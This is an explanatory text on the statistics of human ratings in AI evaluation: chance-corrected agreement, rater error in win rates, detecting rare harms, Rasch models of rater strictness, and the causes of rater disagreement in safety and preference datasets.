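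Kappa changes with how common unsafe responses are, even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. If two raters each catch 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, independently of each other, their kappa would be about 0.65 on a test set where half the responses are unsafe. It would be about 0.06 on ordinary conversations where one response in 1,000 is unsafe. So a kappa from a test set full of harmful requests can't be applied to deployment, and any kappa is hard to interpret without the flagging rate.

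Lopsided scores have the same effect outside safety. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores that Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave to summaries of news articles. They used a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. On factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score out of 7 in 68.5% of cases, and the weighted kappa was 0.50. On coverage of the article's content, exact matches were much rarer, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.48. Most raters gave accuracy a 7 most of the time, so their scores could easily match by chance.

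### Agreement in published studies

Correcting for chance also allows a rough comparison between tasks with different numbers of options. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing from four texts in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project, and 73% of the time when choosing from two summaries in the later one. If every option is equally likely, chance agreement is 25% for four options and 50% for two, so the corrected figures are 0.47 and 0.46. By this measure, the researchers were no more consistent with one another in the later project, but agreement between raters and researchers rose to 0.54, from between 0.17 and 0.25 in 2019, based on the percentages in that paper's table.

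Most other published figures lack the detail needed for this correction. Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time when evaluating the company's early assistant. Touvron and colleagues' 2023 paper on Meta's Llama 2 models reported agreement as AC2, a version of Gwet's statistic for ordered scales. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four human preferences for each pair of responses. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, had students compare responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

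| Study | What people judged | Who is compared | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Best of four texts | Researcher and rater | 38–44% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two Reddit summaries | Two raters | 72% in the training data |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two news summaries | Two raters | 66.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Assistant responses | Two training raters | 72.6% (± 1.5) |
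| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Assistant responses | Two held-out raters | 77.3% (± 1.3) |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Better of two assistant responses | Researcher and crowd worker | About 63% |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Two responses, on a 7-point scale | Three raters | AC2 of 0.37–0.55 |
| *HREF*, 2024 | Better of two responses, 11 kinds of task | One rater and the others | 67.0% on average |
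| *RMB*, 2024 | More helpful of two responses | Student raters | 70% |
| *RMB*, 2024 | More harmless of two responses | Student raters | 86% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Better of two responses, or neither, on Anthropic's 2022 data | Two students | 59%, kappa 0.40 |
| GDPval, 2025 | Professional work by models and people | Two experts | About 71% |
| *FIGS*, 2026 | Severity of sycophancy, four points | Two trained raters | 53–55% exact matches |

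These studies differ in too many other ways to be ranked by the quality of their raters. The handling of ties alone can change a figure by 20 points. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person had no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev's figure rises from 59% to 81% if comparisons on which a student abstained are counted as agreement.

The difficulty of the pairs matters about as much. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters comparing two outputs of one model, to about 85%, for the most proficient raters comparing a weak model's summary with a human one. In HREF, average human agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types. Touvron and colleagues found lower agreement when two models were closely matched. If a developer's raters agree less on each new release, the raters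 may therefore be worse, or the models may just be better and harder to tell apart.

Helping raters can also raise agreement. RMB's raters saw a list of key features for each prompt, some of them written by Claude 3 Opus, and picked the five they thought most important before deciding. Giving everyone the same list probably made their choices more alike, whether or not it contained the right features.

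### What rater error does to a win rate

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy, given two strong assumptions: that each comparison has a right answer, and that raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability $a$ and they agree 73% of the time, then

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $a \approx 0.84$. (The equation also has a solution at 0.16, for raters who are usually wrong.)

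Now suppose the new model truly gives the better response to 60% of prompts. Raters will credit it with most of those wins, and also with some of the comparisons it should have lost:

$$w_{\text{observed}} = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w) = 0.84 \times 0.60 + 0.16 \times 0.40 \approx 0.57$$

Independent errors pull every win rate towards 50%. They don't change which model is ahead, but they make the lead harder to detect. A test needs about 194 comparisons with perfect raters, but about 424 with these raters, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% at the 5% significance level.

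One way to reduce the error is to have several raters judge each pair. The majority of three such raters would be right about 93% of the time, and the test would then need only about 262 pairs. But that takes 786 judgements rather than 424, so when prompts are plentiful and judgements are expensive, it is better to collect single judgements on more prompts. This supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect mostly one label per comparison. Using more raters per pair makes sense when prompts are scarce, or when someone needs the right label for a particular response.

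Their data also allow a rough check on the assumption that errors are independent. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If all of them erred independently, the majority of three raters should have matched a researcher about 79% of the time, which is close to the reported 77%. But this check can't detect errors that raters and researchers share, so the raters' real accuracy could be far below 84%.

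The calculation also assumes that raters are equally likely to make a mistake in either model's favour. If one model writes more persuasively and raters tend to forgive its mistakes, its observed win rate can exceed the true one, and adding comparisons will make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it. Where the 27% disagreement reflects real differences in taste, there is no single right answer for raters to miss. A win rate of 57% is then the share of judgements that favoured the model, and it does not underestimate a true rate of 60%.

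### Ranking several models and drawing honest error bars

The Bradley–Terry formula, which links a reward model's scores to raters' choices, can also rank whole models. Each model gets a single strength in place of a response's score, and the gap between two strengths gives the chance that one model beats the other. An analyst fixes one model's strength at zero and chooses the other strengths to make the observed wins and losses as probable as possible.

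Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats model C in 70 of 100. The fitted gaps are 0.41 and 0.85. Adding them gives a gap of 1.25 between A and C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. This makes it practical to rank dozens of models without comparing every pair.

The prediction fails if raters then compare A with C directly and A wins only 55% of the time, because no set of three strengths will fit all the results. Perhaps raters look for accuracy when comparing A with B and for tone when comparing A with C, but the formula allows for only one quality. Lambert lists this among the general weaknesses of preference data: people's choices shift with context and framing, involve many qualities at once, and can even form a cycle when the options are complex, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

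Rater error also shrinks the measured gap between models. A true win rate of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41, but noisy raters produce a win rate of 57%, which lowers the gap to 0.27. On the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use, the lead falls from about 70 points to 47. Gaps measured with careful raters therefore can't be compared directly with gaps measured with careless ones.

Judgements of the same prompt are not independent, but the usual error bars are calculated as if they were. Suppose five raters each compare a new model with an old one on the same 200 prompts, and the new model wins 55% of the 1,000 judgements. Treating the judgements as independent gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, or a range of 51.9% to 58.1%, so the new model seems to be ahead.

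To allow for the repetition, an analyst can divide the number of judgements by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of raters per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between their judgements of the same prompt. When raters agree 73% of the time and wins are split fairly evenly, $\rho$ is about 0.46. The divisor is 2.84, and the 1,000 judgements carry as much information as about 352 independent ones. The margin grows to 5.2 points and the range now includes 50%. Oddly enough, the better the raters agree, the less each extra one contributes. If they agreed perfectly, five raters would be worth exactly one.

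Repeated raters create a similar problem. Suppose the five raters preferred the new model in 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% of their comparisons, perhaps because some of them like long answers. The average is still 55%, but these five are a small sample of the raters a developer could have hired. The average across all those potential raters could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 45% to 65%, however many prompts each of the five reads. A common remedy is to repeatedly resample whole prompts and whole raters, rather than single judgements, and report how much the win rate varies. With only a few raters, even this tends to understate the uncertainty.

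### Rare harms

Serious safety failures are harder to measure than win rates near 50%. They may occur in at most one response in 1,000, so raters can easily find none in a test.

If a model breaks a rule at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ randomly chosen responses is $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 responses, this is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1%. So a developer who finds no violations in 3,000 responses can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of responses. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 responses with no violations.

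A limit of 0.1% may not be reassuring, because a model that writes a million responses a day could stay within it and still produce up to 1,000 violations. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and it assumes that raters miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of violations, the limit rises to 0.125%.

Most of the responses that raters flag as unsafe may be safe. Two figures describe a rater's errors on a yes-or-no safety question: sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses that the rater flags, and specificity, the share of safe responses that the rater passes. If 0.1% of 100,000 responses are unsafe, raters with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would be expected to flag 80 unsafe responses and 999 safe ones.

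| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,079 flags, 999 (about 93%) are false. The raters wrongly flag only 1% of safe responses, but there are 999 safe responses for every unsafe one. Using the flag rate as the prevalence would give 1.08%, more than ten times the true rate of 0.1%.

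If the raters' error rates are known, a simple formula undoes the distortion:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here the correction gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.1%. This estimate is extremely sensitive to the specificity. Assuming 99.1% instead of 99% would more than double it to 0.23%, and assuming 98.9% would make it slightly negative. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 responses already known to be safe. The correction works far better for common behaviour. At a true prevalence of 20%, using 98.9% instead of 99% would change the estimate only from 20% to 19.9%.

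For rare harms, a second reading usually helps more than an algebraic correction. If a second rater had to confirm each flag, and the two erred independently, 64 true flags and about 10 false ones would remain, but 36 of the 100 unsafe responses would be missed. In practice, the second rater will repeat some of the first one's false alarms, particularly on borderline material such as a warning about mixing cleaning products. Misses are harder to find than false alarms. Only 20 of the 98,921 responses that the first rater passed are unsafe, so a check of 1,000 of them would probably find none.

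Developers do not always have responses with known labels. In that case, a method from Dawid and Skene can estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity from the raters' labels alone. When several people label the same responses, someone who often disagrees with the rest is probably making more errors, so the method gives that person's labels less weight. It assumes that raters' errors are independent among responses with the same true label. That assumption fails when some responses are hard for everyone.

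Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the standard version doesn't reproduce the patterns in real rating data. They add terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad, and how easy it is to guess. They also address the problem that labels alone fit two explanations equally well: either most raters are right, or most are wrong and every true label is reversed. The analyst has to decide whether to rule out the second.

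### Whether anyone could repeat the evaluation

These calculations require the number of raters, the number of responses they judged, and how often they agreed, but published evaluations often omit these facts. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge longer generated texts. Only 46% of the papers reported any agreement figure, and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests. None had calculated the required sample size in advance. About half described the guidelines raters followed.

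The studies were also typically small, with a median of three raters and 170 judged samples among the papers that reported these numbers. If the samples were pairwise comparisons by raters who agree 73% of the time, a study of that size would detect a true 60% win rate only about four times in ten. Mei and colleagues credited a paper for giving any information on a point, so the real gaps in reporting are probably wider.

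Agreement figures are easy to get wrong, even in careful work. Mei and colleagues measured their own coders' agreement on just five papers. They report 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, in their methods section, but 73% and 0.54 in a sample paragraph they offer as a model of good reporting.

The most direct test of an evaluation is to repeat it with new raters. ReproHum, a project that coordinates such repeats across many laboratories, had trouble finding studies it could repeat. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues found that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to reproduce and had enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made it questionable whether repeating them was worthwhile.

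Some repeats have largely confirmed the original results. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 claims, raters ranked a reference explanation and two from competing models by how well they covered the important points. The numbers changed slightly, but the main conclusions about the models stayed the same. This is encouraging, although it concerns a single criterion and 40 claims. A repeat that follows the original instructions also keeps any flaws in them, so a successful one is evidence of reliability rather than validity.

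### Separating strict raters from poor responses

Agreement statistics treat all disagreement alike. But if one rater is consistently stricter than another, an analyst can estimate the difference and correct for it. Examiners face this problem when different people mark the same essay question, and several studies in 2026 applied one of their tools, the many-facet Rasch model, to AI evaluation.

The original Rasch model describes a test. The chance that a candidate answers an item correctly depends on the candidate's ability minus the item's difficulty, passed through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, gives one reason for the model's special status: a simple total score holds all the information about ability that the answers contain. The many-facet version adds the rater:

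$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a response gets score $k$ rather than the score just below it. On the right, $\theta$ is the response's quality, $\delta$ is the difficulty of doing well on the criterion (say, factual accuracy), $\rho$ is the rater's strictness, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step up to score $k$.

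If a response's quality exceeds the criterion's difficulty by 0.5 in a pass-or-fail test with $\tau = 0$, a lenient rater with $\rho = -1$ would pass it 82% of the time and a strict rater with $\rho = 1$ would pass it 38% of the time. If the lenient rater judged mostly model A and the strict rater mostly model B, A would look much better even if the two models were equally good.

The statistical model can separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the responses only if raters' assignments overlap. When one person judges all of A's responses and another judges all of B's, no calculation can show whether low scores come from a harsh rater or a bad model. Developers therefore have to plan the overlap before they assign the work.

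Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted this kind of model to 6,312 ratings by 15 raters of news summaries from 19 sources, including AI models, people and a program that copies an article's first three sentences. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict raters also kept to the middle of the scale, which hides differences between good and bad summaries. By average raw score, the best AI model was trained without human feedback and ranked between the human-written summaries and the copied sentences. After adjustment, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

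This reversal would matter to anyone choosing a model, but the evidence for it is thin. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. It isn't obvious why correcting for harshness would change the order of the sources. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted their statistical model to each source separately, because a joint version didn't produce stable estimates, and scores from separate fits may not share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept. The rater profiles are more useful for now, since a manager can use them to decide whom to retrain and for what.

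Rasch models can also be used to check whether a rating scale works at all. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Seventy of the comments had more than 200 ratings each, which provided the overlap between raters. The researchers had nine language models answer the same questions and placed them on the same scale as the human raters. All nine attributed hateful features to comments more readily than the median person did.

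On the question about violence, the nine models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. Yet the estimated steps between the five answers were out of order, so that moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" could take less than moving to "agree". The high alpha would not have revealed this problem, since the models were consistent on a scale whose points did not mark increasing amounts of anything. People had run into similar trouble with the question about genocide, and the collection's creators had already reduced its five answers to two.

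After a statistical model accounts for quality, criterion and rater strictness, the remaining errors, called residuals, point to cases that are hard to judge. If the model predicts that a rater will give a summary 3.8 and the rater gives it 2, the size of the residual is 1.8. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) averaged the size of these residuals for 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, once for eight human raters and once for 17 small open-weight language models acting as judges.

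People's and models' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the three human experts and the seven larger models. But the two groups hardly agreed on which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.09 in both comparisons. Judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its article was hardest for the models, with 75% of those cases counted as hard for them, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people to judge, with 57% of cases counted as hard, compared with 35% for the models.

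The judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the much stronger models that developers use as graders. If it does, a grader that matches people's average scores could still be unreliable on cases that people find easy, and its developers would need to identify those cases before deciding what to send to human raters. Cong and colleagues note that a large residual can come from raters who disagree with one another or from something the statistical model leaves out, so its size alone doesn't show its cause.

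## Finding out why raters disagree

Raters can disagree for several reasons, and fixing one can make another worse. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether it is ever acceptable to smack a four-year-old. The model replies that some countries allow it, that some parents treat it as a last resort, and that researchers advise against it. Ten raters are told to mark the reply unsafe "if it encourages harm to a child". Four mark it unsafe and six mark it safe.

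Some of the ten raters may have been tired and clicked without reading. Some may think that a reply "encourages" smacking if it fails to condemn it. Others may understand the instruction but regard all smacking as abuse. A few may never have thought about the question and would answer differently next week. The developer should throw out careless judgements and rewrite the instruction if it is ambiguous. But if the four objectors hold a considered view, discarding their labels hides a real objection. If nobody has a considered view, hiring another ten raters won't help much.

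### The data that separate the causes

Any of these causes could produce the same six-to-four split, so one round of labels can't distinguish between them. The table shows what to expect from four further kinds of data.

| | Careless or tired rater | Ambiguous item or instruction | Settled difference in values or background | No stable view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater sees the item again | Answer often changes, even on easy items | Answer may change, or stay the same if the rater has settled on one reading | Answer stays the same | Answer often changes, mainly on contested items |
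| Raters repeat the task with a clearer instruction | Little change | Agreement rises | Little change | Agreement may rise, because the rule supplies an answer |
| Raters write down their reasons | Reasons are missing or don't fit the response | Reasons show different readings of the same words | Reasons show the same reading but different priorities | Reasons change between occasions |
| Several raters from each known group | No pattern by group | A pattern only if groups read the words differently | Groups often differ | No lasting pattern by group |

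An investigation can start with items that the same rater judges twice. If raters did not differ from one another, two raters would agree as often as one rater agrees with their own earlier judgement, so the gap between those two rates measures lasting differences between raters. For example, if two raters agree on 73% of responses, and a rater who sees a response again gives the same verdict 90% of the time, then 10 of the 27 points of disagreement come from individual inconsistency and 17 from lasting differences.

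The 17-point gap between raters' self-consistency (90%) and their agreement with each other (73%) could reflect different values, or an unclear instruction that each rater consistently reads in their own way. To find out, the developer clarifies the instruction and has everyone label the responses again. If agreement rises to 83% and self-consistency stays at 90%, the wording accounted for 10 of the 17 points, and the other 7 come from values, background and taste. Raters also contradict their own earlier labels 10% of the time. To find out why, the developer compares how often this happens on easy and contested items. Raters who change their labels even on plainly safe replies are probably careless.

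The clarification has to explain what the words mean without telling raters which rating to give. If a rule said that any reply mentioning legal smacking is unsafe, all ten raters would give the same rating, including those who think the rule is silly. Asking raters separately whether the reply breaks the rule and whether they personally find it harmful avoids this problem.

Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their answers. On a $5,000 job of 10,000 judgements, 500 repeats would add $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough. That will catch somebody who clicks at random, but it is too few to rank ordinary raters, because a rater who repeats 80% of their verdicts has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points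 on 20 items.

Asking raters to judge the same item again also doesn't detect consistent misunderstandings. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will still agree with their own earlier ratings. Written reasons or interviews can reveal the difference.

### Careless raters and unclear texts

Developers can often spot careless raters without considering their opinions. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers had 123 people in the US rate every conversation, then removed 19 of them for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. To check speed, they counted how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120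 seconds per conversation.

Removing raters because they disagree with everyone else is riskier, since an honest rater with a rare view would also be flagged. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings together with those of 990 more conversations, and treated unusually frequent disagreement as one warning sign. They checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone, which reduces the risk but leaves the decision to the inspector's judgement.

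If a text is ambiguous, many kinds of rater should disagree about it, including language models, which don't get tired. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this on yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text uses moral rhetoric. The three authors and 13 models labelled 100 texts per task using the same written definitions, and 165 crowd workers labelled a selection of the texts.

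The models disagreed mostly on the texts on which the three people also disagreed. Average disagreement among the models was about 0.08 where the people were unanimous and 0.24 to 0.25 where they split, on a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (the models split evenly). Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that split the three people. A developer could therefore run several models on a batch of texts and have people inspect those on which the models disagree.

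Cong and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relation between which summaries people found hard to score and which ones models did. But their judges were all small models, and they compared errors in numerical scores rather than disagreements over yes-or-no labels. Nakamura and colleagues didn't study chatbot responses, so developers should test the method on their own material before relying on it.

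Nakamura and colleagues also tried clarifying the instructions for one task, about an adversary's domestic politics. They added sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases, then relabelled the same texts. Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the gain could have come from familiarity, since they had written the new instructions and seen the texts before. But labels from most of the recent models also matched the people's labels more closely, and familiarity can't explain that, so the new wording probably accounted for much of the gain. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

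### Tastes, values and backgrounds

Much disagreement remains even when instructions are clear and raters are attentive. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of paired responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with several ratings per pair. Not counting pairs on which no rater felt strongly, raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

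| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

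In one pair of responses, both answered a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One was 356 words long and the other was 53. Raters could reasonably prefer either, and no instruction about accuracy would settle the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual tastes rather than mistakes. Their evidence supports only part of this, because they inferred the causes from the responses and none of their ten categories covers a rater who wasn't paying attention. If two of four raters had picked a necklace answer at random, the researchers would probably still have attributed the disagreement to length. Without repeated ratings, they also couldn't tell a lasting taste for short answers from a passing mood. The table is best read as a list of things raters could have disagreed about.

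Comparing demographic groups can also help explain why raters disagree. In one DICES conversation, a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching in the US is an obvious possible explanation. But the groups are small, and a gap that large would arise by chance in about 2% of evenly split conversations.

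Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but strong effects of the two combined. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. A rater pool balanced by race and by gender separately can therefore still have too few raters from a combination that matters. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only 24 East Asian raters of any gender. Age had an effect by itself, with each older group giving an estimated 35% fewer safe ratings, although one graph caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

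Demographic labels are weak predictors of any one person's ratings. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 150 mostly borderline prompts and had 100 people in the US rate the harmfulness of each from 0 to 100, following their own values. Raters who had seen more abuse online gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But rater traits like these, including psychological measures, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. The content of the prompts explained 27%.

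People could still differ in lasting ways that these traits don't capture. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict a person's ratings. Its average error was about 20 points when it was given 100 of that person's other ratings, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. The person's other ratings would not have helped if they were purely random. However, part of the improvement may come from learning that a person is strict or often uses the top of the scale, rather than from learning what they consider harmful. A Rasch model separates out the first kind of difference.

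### Raters with no settled view

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings used to train models express no real preference. They point to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who faced the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. They sort ratings into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no opinion but has to enter something.
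- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
- A measurement artefact comes from confusion or inattention.
- A genuine preference stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

Their first test used PRISM, a set of conversations in which 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated models' responses. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), raters received no guidelines. They moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they never saw.

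Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

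These repeats are imperfect evidence that a rater changed their mind. PRISM raters saw responses from up to four models to their opening message, so the score for "Hi there!" may have depended on the other responses shown beside it. In later turns they saw two responses from a single model. If the two were identical, a rater who felt obliged to pick a winner might have moved the sliders apart, which may explain some of the 44 cases.

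The 57% is also a share of the reversals, not of all ratings, and it depends on how the researchers sorted them. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine a reasonable preference about the content, so they counted all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. People plausibly have no stable opinion of "Hi there!", but that isn't very worrying. The argument matters most for questions of value, but only four of the 44 cases concerned those, and none of the four was classified as a non-attitude.

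The paper also reports, more alarmingly, that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of the similar pairs they rated. This figure probably comes from a larger comparison of about 44,000 pairs matched by prompt but not by response. Many of these pairs would be different models' answers to the same prompt, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the second test used seven pairs of similar ones. The researchers judged three pairs equivalent in meaning, and 17% of the ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

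That person may well have reacted to the wording or misread the second prompt. But the group's averages also differed, at 80 and 65, so perhaps the two requests didn't seem equivalent to many raters. A single researcher had decided which pairs were equivalent. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, and only 8% of ratings put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points. If most people had no view, such reversals should have been far more common.

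Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the effect of leaving out inconsistent raters. Because they had no repeated items, they measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation expected from random sets of that person's ratings. They counted raters with a low ratio as consistent.

This ratio can make a careful rater look inconsistent. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from an academic question to a request for a method. One rater gives all five a 90, while another gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the prompts get worse. The first rater's scores average 90 and don't vary within the theme. The second rater's scores average 50 and vary widely, so this rater would tend to count as inconsistent for noticing differences that the dataset's creators included deliberately.

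This could help explain the main result, that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half. The researchers interpret this gap as evidence that unstable judgements lean towards leniency. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. When the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters, keeping only the consistent half changed the majority label on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. Keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results.

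Filtering out inconsistent raters probably wouldn't exclude a particular social group, because demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. But it would remove lenient judgements disproportionately, since the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. The measure can't show whether those judgements were noise or a legitimate view. A developer could find out by giving the lenient raters the same prompts again two weeks later. If they mostly repeat their answers, the filter would be excluding a real opinion.

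The recommendation to test ratings for stability before treating them as preferences is sound and doesn't depend on these results. The evidence that a large share of ratings express no preference is much weaker. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Turning ten judgements into a label

The developer still needs a label for the reply about smacking. Suppose earlier work suggests that six of the ten raters are right 90% of the time and the other four 60% of the time. All four raters who marked the reply unsafe are among the more accurate six.

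| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6 safe, 4 unsafe | Safe |
| Weighting by reliability | 8.8 for unsafe, 6.0 for safe | Unsafe |
| Keeping the distribution | 4 of 10 | 40% unsafe |
| Authority decides | Child-safety lead rules that a reply must not present smacking as an option | Unsafe |

Majority vote is simple, but small panels make it unstable. Aroyo and colleagues report that most labelling tasks use only three to five raters. If 40% of all potential raters would call a reply unsafe, a majority vote of three randomly chosen raters would label it unsafe 35% of the time. A model trained on the majority label also gets no information about how the raters split. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one reward model trained on combined labels predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when raters agreed on the better one, and still predicted a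 gap of 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

In the weighted vote, each rater's vote has weight $\ln(a/(1-a))$, where $a$ is the rater's estimated accuracy. A 90% rater gets a weight of 2.2 and a 60% rater gets 0.4. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the calculation gives a 94% probability that the reply is unsafe. That is high confidence for a split panel, and it depends on assuming that there is one right answer and that raters err independently.

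Huang, Zong and colleagues apply a related idea to training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate raters' reliability, give more influence to examples on which people agree, and report better results than standard methods. This makes sense when the disagreement is mostly error. But if raters disagree because their values differ, a method that infers reliability from agreement with others will rate people with minority views as less reliable, however carefully they work.

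Keeping the distribution preserves that view and lets a developer check which raters gave which judgements. Suppose four of the ten raters grew up where smacking is illegal, and three of them marked the reply unsafe, compared with one of the other six. If 80% of the product's users come from such places, reweighting the groups to match raises the unsafe share from 40% to 63%. But the groups are tiny, and even the original 40% has a margin of error from roughly 17% to 69%. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of opinion rather than one score. These models were better than single-score models at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Somebody still has to decide how much objection should rule out a reply, because the chatbot must give the parent some answer.

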